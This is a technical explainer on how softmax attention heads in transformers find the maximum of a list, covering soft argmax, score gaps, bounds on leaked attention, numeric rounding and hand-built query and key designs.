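# How softmax attention heads find the maximum: soft argmax, score gaps and proofs of accuracy

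## What a max-finding attention head does

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items and moves information between them through units called attention heads. A head gives every item a score, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the items. If one score is far enough above the others, softmax puts nearly all the weight on that item, and the output is close to that item's vector. A head that scores larger numbers higher can therefore find the largest number in a list.

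Finding a maximum is a simple case of sharp attention, which transformers use often and in which a head puts its weight on very few items. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, list several mechanisms that researchers have found in large transformers, and observe that the heads involved always look sharp on inputs like those in training.

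### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

The items in the sequence are called tokens, and the set of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In a model that handles lists of numbers, each number, such as 47 or 48, can be a single token. Tokens are only labels, so the network's weights have to encode the fact that 48 is greater than 47.

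The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table $W_E$. Attention on its own ignores the order of the list, so the transformer introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position. The sum is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running total with one vector per position. Every layer reads its input from this total and adds its output to it, without overwriting it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at a position into one number, the output logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the token with the largest output logit.

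Most transformers also contain layers that process each position separately. Researchers usually leave these layers out of the small models they use to study max-finding, so that one attention head finds the maximum on its own.

### One attention head, step by step

Four matrices define a head: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the residual stream vectors of a list of $n$ tokens, and consider what the head computes for the last position. It multiplies the last token's vector by the query matrix, and every token's vector, including the last, by the key and value matrices:

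$$q = W_Q x_n, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The attention score of token $j$ is the dot product of the query with that token's key, $s_j = q \cdot k_j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(\beta s_i)},$$

where $\beta$ is the score scale, a positive factor that multiplies all the scores alike. Its reciprocal is the temperature, a name that comes from physics. The head then forms the weighted average $r = \sum_j w_j v_j$, multiplies it by $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position.

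The same thing happens at every other position, with that position's token supplying the query. In models of the GPT type a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Only the last position has access to the complete list, so that is where a max-finding model has to give its answer. (A warning for anyone who goes on to the literature: some papers, that of Veličković and colleagues among them, use "logit" for attention scores, which invites confusion with the output logits.)

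Vaswani and colleagues set the score scale to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Their $d_k$ was 64, so the scale was 1/8. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without scaling, vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. They suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient, the slope that training follows, almost vanishes. A max-finding head has to end up in such a region anyway, because it needs sharp weights. Larger entries in its matrices can put it there. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ doubles every score, which affects the weights in the same way as doubling $\beta$.

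### Maximum, argmax and soft argmax

In the list 5, 2, 9, 7, the maximum is 9 and the argmax is its position, the third. We can write the argmax as a one-hot vector, (0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The entries of this vector are the attention weights used in hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

Hard attention is awkward to train because its one-hot vector has zero slope under small changes in the scores, then jumps when one score overtakes another. Softmax is a smooth substitute with a usable slope everywhere. "Soft argmax" is a more informative name for what a max-finding head does. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls the function "softargmax" and considers the usual name a misnomer, since the function smooths the argmax. Veličković and colleagues agree in a footnote but keep the old name,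 mainly to match widely used software.

The function that does approximate the maximum is log-sum-exp:

$$\mathrm{lse}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\beta s_j).$$

It returns a single number where soft argmax returns a list of weights. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, give the short proof that it stays close to the maximum. The sum contains the term $\exp(\beta s_{\max})$ and has $n$ terms, none larger than that one, so it lies between $\exp(\beta s_{\max})$ and $n \exp(\beta s_{\max})$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

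$$s_{\max} \le \mathrm{lse}(s) \le s_{\max} + \frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

Some of the optimisation literature also calls log-sum-exp "softmax", which causes part of the confusion. Soft argmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp, so when one token's score increases slightly, log-sum-exp increases by about that amount times the token's weight. Similarly, the true maximum increases by the full amount if that token has the largest score, and otherwise stays the same.

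### What the score scale does

Adding the same constant to every score changes no weight, because the constant cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. The scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 101, 102, 103 give identical weights. Softmax also keeps the scores in order, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) records in a list of the function's properties: a token with a higher score never gets less weight than a token with a lower one, whatever the temperature. Only the differences between scores matter, then, and the score scale decides how much they matter. For the scores 1, 2, 3:

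| Score scale β | Weight on score 1 | Weight on score 2 | Weight on score 3 | Weighted average of the scores | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.2447 | 0.6652 | 2.575 | 3.408 |
| 2 | 0.0159 | 0.1173 | 0.8668 | 2.851 | 3.071 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0473 | 0.9503 | 2.948 | 3.017 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0180 | 0.9817 | 2.981 | 3.005 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 2.993 | 3.001 |

At a scale of 1, a third of the weight is on the wrong tokens, and at a scale of 5, less than one per cent is. As the scale increases, the weighted average approaches 3 from below, because any weight on the wrong tokens lowers it, while log-sum-exp approaches 3 from above.

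If $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, every exponential tends to 1 and each of the $n$ tokens gets weight $1/n$: the head computes a plain average. The opposite limit takes one more step, which *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on language-model reasoning, writes out in full. Suppose $m$ tokens tie for the highest score $s_{\max}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $\exp(\beta s_{\max})$ gives

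$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta (s_i - s_{\max}))}{m + \sum_{j \text{ not tied}} \exp(\beta (s_j - s_{\max}))}.$$

If a token's score is below the maximum, $s_j - s_{\max}$ is negative, so $e^{\beta(s_j - s_{\max})}$ goes to zero as $\beta$ grows. The token's weight therefore goes to 0, and the weight of each of the $m$ tokens tied for the maximum goes to $1/m$. For example, the weights for the scores 1, 3, 3 approach (0, ½, ½). If only one token has the maximum score, the weights approach a one-hot vector. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* defines hard attention slightly differently, as picking one of the tied tokens arbitrarily.

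At any finite score scale, every weight in a list of two or more tokens stays strictly between 0 and 1, so the weights never reach the one-hot limit. How close the largest weight comes to 1 depends on the gap, the difference between the highest attention score and another token's. At a scale of 5, changing the scores from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2.9, 3 lowers the top token's weight from 0.993 to 0.622, and nearly all the lost weight goes to the token with the second-highest score.

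Gao and Pavel also describe the soft argmax as the solution of an optimisation problem, which makes both limits easy to remember. Among all sets of weights that add up to one, it is the only one that maximises

$$\sum_j w_j s_j + \frac{1}{\beta} H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j.$$

The first term is the average score, which is highest when all the weight is on the top token. The second is the entropy, which measures how even the weights are and is highest when they are all equal. The score scale determines how much each term counts relative to the other.

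### QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path

Whether a head finds the maximum depends on the scores it assigns, and whether the model then answers correctly depends on what the head does with the token it selects. Elhage and colleagues showed how to separate these two questions. In a model with a single head, the output logits at the last position are the unembedding of the original vector plus the unembedding of whatever the head added. Multiplying out gives

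$$\text{output logits} = \underbrace{W_U x_n}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_j w_j \, \underbrace{W_U W_O W_V}_{\text{OV circuit}} \, x_j, \qquad s_j = x_n^{\top} \underbrace{W_Q^{\top} W_K}_{\text{QK circuit}} x_j.$$

The QK circuit sets the attention score for each pair of query and key tokens, which determines how much the head attends to each key token. The OV circuit determines what an attended token adds to the output logits. The direct path is the contribution that the last token makes without passing through the head. The last token is also one of the keys, so it can contribute through the head as well.

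Ignoring positions, we can multiply the embedding table into each of these products to get three square tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score of one token when another supplies the query. An entry in the OV table is how much full attention to one token adds to the output logit of another. With 64 tokens, each table has 4,096 entries, few enough to plot and inspect. Elhage and colleagues count about 2.5 billion entries in a single expanded OV table for a language model with about 50,000 tokens.

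One argument for treating the circuits separately is a thought experiment. If we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the output logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the non-linearity of such a model is in the softmax, which a max-finding head uses to pick out the largest token.

For the list 5, 2, 9, 7, the QK circuit must give 9 the highest score when 7 supplies the query. The OV circuit must turn attention to 9 into a large output logit for 9. The direct path, which carries only the final 7, must be too weak to change the prediction. Suppose a head scores each number by its own value, with a score scale of 1, an OV circuit that adds each token's weight to that token's output logit, and no direct path. The weights, and hence the output logits, are 0.016 for 5, 0.001 for 2, 0.866 for 9 and 0.117 for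 7. The model correctly predicts 9, although more than 13 per cent of the attention goes to the other numbers. If the head instead carried the numbers themselves as values, that attention would cause an error, because the head would output their weighted average, about 8.70, rather than 9.

Copying also makes ties harmless. In the list 9, 4, 9, 1, the two nines share the top weight equally, and both halves go to the same output logit. Ties would be a problem for a model that had to report the position of the maximum.

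### The max-of-K task

The max-of-K task is to output the largest of K input numbers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of four integers from 0 to 63, with repeats allowed and every list equally likely. For the input 5, 2, 9, 7, the correct output is 9. A model is right if its output logit for the true maximum is larger than all its other logits at the last position. The paper's model has one layer, one attention head, vectors of 32 entries and 8,320 parameters. The trained versions use attention to select the maximum and then copy it to the output.

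Researchers choose such a small task because they can enumerate every input. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists, and a computer can run the model on each one and count the errors to get its exact accuracy. Anyone can then check an explanation of the mechanism or a proved accuracy bound against that figure. Adding one more number to each list would multiply the number of lists by 64, to more than a billion. Gross and colleagues settled on four numbers because those were the longest lists they could feasibly check exhaustively.

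Even small models can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have so far failed to understand one with 432. They set a demanding standard, requiring an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by deduction from its structure. The networks that find the second-largest number are also recurrent, processing the list one number at a time without attention heads, and their inputs are real numbers, so it is impossible to enumerate them all.

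## Calculating how much attention leaks to the wrong tokens

A head's leaked attention is the total weight it puts on every token except the highest-scoring one. It depends only on the score scale and the score gaps, so we can calculate it without knowing anything else about the model.

### The exact leak

Suppose for now that a single token has the highest score, and let $g_j = s_{\max} - s_j$ be the gap of each other token. After the same division by $\exp(\beta s_{\max})$ as before, the top token's term is 1 and every other token's term is $e^{-\beta g_j}$. If $S$ is the sum of those other terms, then

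$$S = \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-\beta g_j}, \qquad w_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+S}, \qquad \text{leak} = \frac{S}{1+S}.$$

In the earlier example, where the list 5, 2, 9, 7 is scored by value, the gaps are 4, 7 and 2. This gives $S = 0.0183 + 0.0009 + 0.1353 = 0.1546$, so the leak is $0.1546/1.1546$, or 13.4 per cent. The runner-up, 7, receives 88 per cent of the leaked attention.

The leak increases with $S$, and every extra token adds a positive term to $S$. Adding a token below the maximum therefore always takes some weight from the top token, as *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) points out in a proof about attention to a fixed position. The loss can range from negligible to severe. The leak never exceeds $S$, so $S$ is a convenient upper bound, and the two are almost equal when $S$ is small (the leak is 0.0099 for $S = 0.01$).

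### The gap needed for a given leak

Often we know only the smallest gap, $g$, which belongs to the runner-up. Each of the $n-1$ terms in $S$ is then at most $e^{-\beta g}$, and at least one of them is equal to it, so

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}} \;\le\; \text{leak} \;\le\; \frac{n-1}{n-1+e^{\beta g}}.$$

The leak reaches the upper limit when all $n-1$ other tokens have the same score. To guarantee a leak of at most $\varepsilon$, we need $S \le \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ even in that worst case. Setting $S = (n-1)e^{-\beta g}$ and taking logarithms gives

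$$\beta g \;\ge\; \ln \frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The product $\beta g$ is the scaled gap. These are the values it needs to reach:

| Tokens in the list | Leak of at most 10% | Leak of at most 1% | Leak of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |

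Making the list ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the required scaled gap, and so does making the permitted leak ten times smaller. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), a paper on language models with long inputs, gives the same result for retrieval, where the gap must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the input length to guarantee a fixed weight on the target against worst-case distractors.

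The simplest published version of this bound, in *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), limits the leak to $Ne^{-\beta g}$ for $N$ wrong tokens. Keeping the leak to $\varepsilon$ with this bound requires a scaled gap of $\ln(N/\varepsilon)$, which is 0.01 more than necessary for a leak of 1 per cent and 0.69 more for a leak of one half. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing transformer weights by hand, quotes a bound of $2ne^{-\beta g}$ on the sum of the absolute differences between the soft and hard attention weights. That sum is exactly twice the leak, because the top token loses the leaked weight and the other tokens gain it.

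Moderate weights can be enough to reach such gaps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, build transformers whose queries and keys contain only the entries −1, 0 and 1. Their dot products are whole numbers, so two different scores are at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ apart after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Multiplying the query and key matrices each by a constant $c$ multiplies every score by $c^2$. For queries with 128 entries and lists of up to 65,536 tokens, they calculate that $c$ must be about 13.3. This gives a scaled gap of 15.7 and a leak of at most 1/96.

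### Three lists and their gap profiles

The worst-case formula assumes that every wrong token is as close to the top as the runner-up. Real lists can be much kinder than that, or the smallest gap can itself shrink as the list grows. Consider three kinds of list:

- **Copies of the runner-up:** one token leads $n-1$ identical tokens by a gap of 1, with a score scale of 5.
- **Consecutive integers:** the scores are $n$ different whole numbers in a row, again with a score scale of 5.
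- **Evenly spaced values:** $n$ numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal steps, and each number is its own score. The score scale is 15.

At $n = 4$ the scaled gap of the runner-up is 5 in all three.

| Tokens in the list | Leak, copies of the runner-up | Leak, consecutive integers | Leak, evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.67% | 18.9% |
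| 100 | 40.0% | 0.67% | 85.9% |
| 1,000 | 87.1% | 0.67% | 98.5% |

When all the other tokens are copies of the runner-up, the leak is $(n-1)/(n-1+e^5)$, which passes one half at 150 tokens and tends to 1 as the list grows. This is a simple case of dispersion, the decay of every attention weight towards zero as the list grows. Making the score scale grow in proportion to $\ln n$ would prevent it. Dispersion does not require exact copies. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* shows that the top token's weight tends to zero whenever a constant fraction of the tokens stays within a fixed gap of it. For example, if 1 per cent of 100,000 tokens have a scaled gap of 3 or less, $S$ is at least $1{,}000\,e^{-3} \approx 50$, and at least 98 per cent of the attention leaks.

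*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* reports something close to this for heads that attend to the token one, two or three places back. The scores of distant tokens level off, so each additional token adds about the same amount to $S$, and $1/w_{\text{top}}$ should increase roughly linearly with the length of the list. Linear fits explain 91 to 94 per cent of the variance. The largest weight gets smaller as the list grows but stays on the right token.

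Consecutive integers behave quite differently. With $r = e^{-\beta g}$, where $g$ is the step between neighbouring scores, $S$ is the geometric series $r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}$, and

$$\text{leak} = \frac{r - r^n}{1 - r^n} < r = e^{-\beta g}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the length of the list. If the scores are distinct integers that skip some values, even less attention leaks. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, prove a similar bound for scores that fall by at least a fixed step with each position away from the top token, in either direction. They call this pattern a ziggurat. Each step can hold two tokens, one on either side of the top token, so the leak is at most $2e^{-\beta g}$.

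The evenly spaced values also give a geometric series, but their step is $1/(n-1)$, which shrinks as the list grows. The general lower limit on the leak and the bound for equal steps together determine the required score scale almost exactly. For a leak of $\varepsilon$, it must lie between $(n-1)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and $(n-1)\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$. A leak of 1 per cent requires a scale of about 14 for four tokens and about 4,600 for a thousand. The scale must therefore grow like $n$, and growth like $\ln n$ would be far too slow. The worst-case formula, which uses only the smallest gap, overestimates the scale here. For a thousand tokens the gap is 1/999, and the formula gives a scale of about 11,500, two and a half times the scale required.

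Yang and colleagues prove a general result of this type. Any transformer with hard attention has a positive gap at each input length, because only finitely many inputs have that length. If the gap is $1/n^k$ and the embeddings grow no faster than a power of $n$, soft attention can imitate the transformer with a score scale of order $n^k \ln n$. For $k = 1$, this exceeds what the evenly spaced list needs by a factor of $\ln n$, because the theorem must cover every profile of gaps and errors that shrink as the input grows. Brösamle and Eckstein object that such scales imply unrealistically large weights, which they designed their whole-number scores to avoid.

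Gaps can also shrink as the vocabulary grows. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) represents $m$ integers as equally spaced points on a circle. The dot product of a point with itself is 1, and with any other point it is at most $1 - 1/m^2$. Each token takes only two numbers to store, but the guaranteed gap is $1/m^2$, which shrinks as the vocabulary grows even if the list stays short.

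We can describe any list by the function $N(t)$, the number of wrong tokens whose gap is at most $t$. Writing each $e^{-\beta g_j}$ as an integral and adding them up gives

$$S = \int_0^\infty \beta e^{-\beta t}\, N(t)\, dt.$$

The factor $e^{-\beta t}$ is small once $t$ is several times $1/\beta$, so $S$ depends mostly on how many tokens score just below the maximum. In the evenly spaced list of 1,000 tokens with a scale of 15, about 67 tokens score within 1/15 of the maximum, and $S$ is 66.

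Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, use this counting function to explain why earlier analyses recommended different score scales, growing like $(\log n)^{1/2}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$. They prove that the counting function determines a critical scale, above which attention concentrates and below which it doesn't separate the top token from its closest competitors. The different recommendations correspond to different counting functions. For instance, the $(\log n)^{1/2}$ scale arises when the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. About $e^{at}$ tokens then lie within $t$ of the maximum, with $a = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the score scale $\beta$ has to exceed $a$ for $e^{-\beta t}$ to shrink faster than the number of tokens grows.

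### Exact ties

A token that ties for the highest score has a gap of 0 and adds $e^0 = 1$ to $S$. The formula then gives a leak of at least one half, however large the score scale. For a head that copies the largest number, where ties are harmless, the useful quantity is instead the weight on tokens that score below the maximum. If $m$ tokens tie and $S'$ is the sum over the remaining $n - m$, that weight is

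$$\frac{S'}{m + S'} \le (n-m)\,e^{-\beta g},$$

where $g$ is now the smallest gap that is not zero. Both Brösamle and Eckstein and *Spatial Induction Heads* prove the bound on the right.

Extra copies of the maximum reduce the leak. With a scale of 1, the leak is 0.70 per cent for the scores 9, 4, 1 and 0.35 per cent for 9, 4, 9, 1. If every number in a list appears equally often, the counts cancel, so the leak is the same as if each appeared once. Repetition therefore usually adds little to the leak when a thousand whole numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 63. The leak is largest for a list of that size and range when it contains a single 63 and 999 copies of 62.

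Ties need more care when the tied tokens have different value vectors. Hampe and colleagues construct a head that looks up a key in a dictionary, and the query token matches itself as well as the right entry. With hard attention, each of the two gets weight ½. The query token's value vector is zero, so the output would be half the right entry's value vector. They double all the value vectors to compensate.

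A model that has to choose one of the tied tokens needs a tie-breaking term in the scores. Yang and colleagues add $j/(2n)$ to the score of the token at position $j$, which favours the last of the tied tokens. The scores of neighbouring tied tokens then differ by only $1/(2n)$, so the score scale has to grow like $n$. Subtracting $1/j$ instead doesn't require knowing $n$, but the differences get as small as about $1/n^2$, so the scale has to grow like $n^2$. The *Cookbook* repeats a warning from Yang and colleagues that too large a tie-breaking term can lift a lower score above the maximum.

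### Rounding to zero

A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a small enough weight rounds to zero. If every weight below the maximum rounds to zero, soft attention becomes hard attention with ties shared equally, as the *Cookbook* notes. The score gap needed for this depends on the number format. The table assumes that the computer calculates the weights accurately and then rounds each to the nearest number the format can hold.

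| Format | Top weight rounds to 1 if the leak is below | Another weight rounds to 0 if it is below | Scaled gap that ensures this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit half precision | 0.024% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.3 |
| bfloat16 | 0.20% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 92.9 |
| 32-bit single precision | 0.000003% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 104.0 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes with few significant digits. In a list of four tokens, a scaled gap of about 7.3 is enough to round the top weight to exactly 1, but the other weights don't round to zero until the gap is more than twelve times as large. Between those two gaps, the stored weights add up to slightly more than 1. Half precision can instead lose attention by rounding small weights to zero. If a million tokens each have a weight of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, together they hold 2.9 per cent of the total, and all of it is lost.

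Rounding also affects ties. Three tied tokens should each get a weight of 1/3, but the nearest bfloat16 number is 0.33398, and three of those add up to 1.00195. Brösamle and Eckstein show that the weights' rounding errors total at most $2^{-8} + ne^{-\beta g}$ in bfloat16, where $2^{-8}$ is about 0.4 per cent. A larger score scale reduces only the second term. To remove the remaining error, they add a layer that moves any output entry within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to that number.

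Rounding the queries and keys before the softmax can do more serious damage. An earlier construction by Merrill and Sabharwal encodes position $i$ as the vector $(i, 1, -i, -1)$ scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, a query for position 7 gives position 7 the highest score, 0.0003 above position 6. Brösamle and Eckstein found that after rounding to bfloat16, position 6 scores higher. Increasing the score scale would then only shift more attention to the wrong token.

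### The error in the head's output

Hard attention would output the top token's value vector, $v_{\text{top}}$. Since the weights add up to one, the difference between this and the actual weighted average $r$ is

$$r - v_{\text{top}} = \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} w_j\,(v_j - v_{\text{top}}) = \text{leak} \times (\bar v - v_{\text{top}}),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their shares of the leaked attention. The error is therefore exactly the leak times the distance between $v_{\text{top}}$ and $\bar v$, and at most the leak times the distance to the farthest value vector.

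This explains why the output is 8.70 for the list 5, 2, 9, 7 when the values are the numbers themselves. The average of the wrong tokens, weighted by attention, is 6.73, which is 2.27 below 9. They receive 13.4 per cent of the attention, so the output is 13.4 per cent of 2.27, or 0.30, below 9.

Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in the *Cookbook* for a head that retrieves a single bit, 0 or 1, from a list of up to $N$ tokens. They choose a scaled gap of $\ln 8N$, which keeps the error to at most 1/4, and the next layer rounds the result to the nearest bit. Their bound counts the weight missing from the top token and the weight added to the others separately. The exact formula gives a leak of at most 1/8, and the values differ by at most 1, so the error is at most 1/8.

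A large leak can do little harm if the wrong tokens have nearly the right value. In the evenly spaced list of 1,000 numbers, 98.5 per cent of the attention leaks, but most of it goes to numbers just below the maximum. If the head uses the numbers themselves as values, it outputs 0.934, compared with a true maximum of 1. If the model must instead name the exact token, the output logits that the value vectors produce determine whether a leak changes the answer.

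## Writing scores that rank tokens by value

The formulas for leaked attention treat the score gaps as known. To produce those gaps, a head needs query and key matrices that give larger numbers higher scores, whichever token supplies the query.

### A constant query and a rising key

Take the ten numbers 0 to 9 as the vocabulary and embed each one as a one-hot vector with ten entries. Queries and keys with a single entry are enough:

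$$W_Q = (1, 1, 1, \dots, 1), \qquad W_K = (0, 5, 10, \dots, 45).$$

Every token's query is 1, and the key of the number $t$ is $5t$. The score is their product, so the QK circuit is a table of ten identical rows:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 & 10 & \cdots & 45 \\ 0 & 5 & 10 & \cdots & 45 \\ \vdots & & & & \vdots \\ 0 & 5 & 10 & \cdots & 45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Here they are equal, so the score ignores the query altogether. The usual score scale, $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, is 1 for a one-entry key. These are the weights for the list 3, 6, 8, 7:

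| Token | Score | Gap | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 0.00000000001 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 0.99326 |
| 7 | 35 | 5 | 0.00669 |

The query must be positive because it multiplies every score gap, but it doesn't have to be exactly constant. If the query matrix also used the rising weights, a list ending in 0 would have a query of 0, all its scores would be equal, and the head would compute a plain average. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) avoids this problem with an extra token that always supplies the same query. Training alone produces something close to the rank-one design. In the max-of-4 models of Gross and colleagues, the largest rank-one component of the QK table is about 620 times the size of the next.

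### How to space the keys

Since only score differences matter, keys from −22.5 to 22.5 work as well as keys from 0 to 45. The relevant measure of a design's size is therefore its range, the distance from the lowest key to the highest. The score gap it guarantees is the smallest difference between the keys of neighbouring numbers, since the runner-up may be just one below the maximum. For a given range, spacing the keys equally makes this gap as large as possible.

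| Key for the number x | Step from 0 to 1, if the range is 45 | Step from 8 to 9, if the range is 45 | Range needed for steps of at least 5, 10 numbers | The same, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 5 | 5 | 45 | 315 |
| Squares, x² | 0.56 | 9.4 | 405 | 19,845 |
| Powers of two, 2ˣ | 0.09 | 22.5 | 2,555 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Logarithmic, ln(x + 1) | 13.5 | 2.1 | 109 | 1,320 |

Squares and powers of two are convex, meaning that their steps grow with the number. This can help if small maxima are rare. In lists of four random digits, the maximum is 6 or more 87 per cent of the time, and for all of those lists squares give a wider guaranteed gap than linear keys of the same range. Squares do worse on lists such as 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 gets only 37 per cent of the attention, so a head that copies what it attends to answers 0. With linear keys the 1 gets 98 per cent.

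Convex keys also make the gap grow with the maximum. In a list of $n$ distinct non-negative integers, the maximum is at least $n-1$, and squaring the values puts it at least $2n-3$ ahead of the runner-up. Yang and colleagues describe constructions that use high powers of a token's position for this purpose. They also point out that transformers often compute a count $C$ by averaging over the list, which gives $C/n$. Neighbouring counts then differ by only $1/n$, so a head that looks for the most frequent token needs key weights that grow in proportion to the list's length.

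Logarithmic keys are the least attractive option for large values, but they resemble how language models represent numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that hidden states place numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. Other researchers had found a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reconciles the two results, because a logarithmic curve is straight enough over short ranges for linear methods to succeed. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) recovered the logarithm of a number almost perfectly from one layer of Mistral-7B on a controlled dataset, and suggests that the next layer's query and key matrices could learn to read it.

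Suppose a head did so, with the score $c \ln x$. Its weights would be

$$w_j = \frac{x_j^{\,c}}{\sum_i x_i^{\,c}},$$

which depend on the ratios between the numbers. To give 2 a hundred times the weight of 1, $c$ has to be 6.6. To do the same for 99 over 98, it has to be about 454. Noise can also put 98 above 99: for numbers in scientific papers the same method explained only 51 per cent of the variance.

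### Changing the sign to find the minimum

Negating either the query matrix or the key matrix reverses the order of the scores, so the head finds the minimum. In the list 3, 6, 8, 7, the 3 now scores 15 more than the next-highest token, and the other tokens together receive 0.00003 per cent of the attention. The OV circuit doesn't need to change, because it still copies the selected token. If the keys are unevenly spaced, negating them does not change the size of the gaps between them. Keys of $-x^2$ put 0 only 1 ahead of 1, whereas keys of $(9-x)^2$ put it 17 ahead.

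Hsu and Xu give the general form of the linear design for finding the minimum. The number $x$ gets the score $-\eta x$, where the step $\eta$ is about $\ln(n(nd-1))$, $n$ is the length of the list and $d$ is the number of entries in a value vector. At most $1/(nd)$ of the attention then goes to numbers above the minimum. For four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, their construction gives $d = 34$ and a step of about 6.3, so that share is at most 1/136. The value vectors contain only the entries 1 and −1, and any two of them differ in at least a quarter of their entries. The right answer therefore has an output logit of at least 33.5, and every other answer has one of at most 17.13.

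A single head that supports both answers at once is far more expensive. If its scores rise with value, the minimum gets little attention, so its value vector has to stand out against those of all the larger numbers. Scrambling the scores doesn't get around this. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any assignment of scores to $M$ numbers contains a selection of about $\sqrt{M}$ numbers on which the scores only rise or only fall, and one of the two answers is hard to recover on that selection. Hsu and Xu derive the lower bound

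$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{ \left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor \right\},$$

where $p$ is the number of binary places in the value vectors' entries and $\ell$ limits the vectors' length. It assumes that a linear readout produces each answer. For lists of 20,001 numbers from a vocabulary of 100 million, the left side must be at least 10,000. With one head for the minimum and another for the maximum, it is about 680 for each.

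### The largest value that meets a condition

Some tasks need the largest value among only some of the tokens, such as the highest price among the red items. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, needed this filtered maximum for RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They use the language to predict which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve on longer ones. Their construction adds two terms:

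$$s_j = v_j + 2|V| \cdot P(q, k_j).$$

The value $v_j$ is a whole number from 1 to $|V|$, the vocabulary size. The match term $P(q, k_j)$ is 1 if token $j$ meets the condition set by the query token $q$, and 0 otherwise. A matching token scores at least $2|V| + 1$ and any other token at most $|V|$, so every match outscores every non-match, and matches with larger values score higher.

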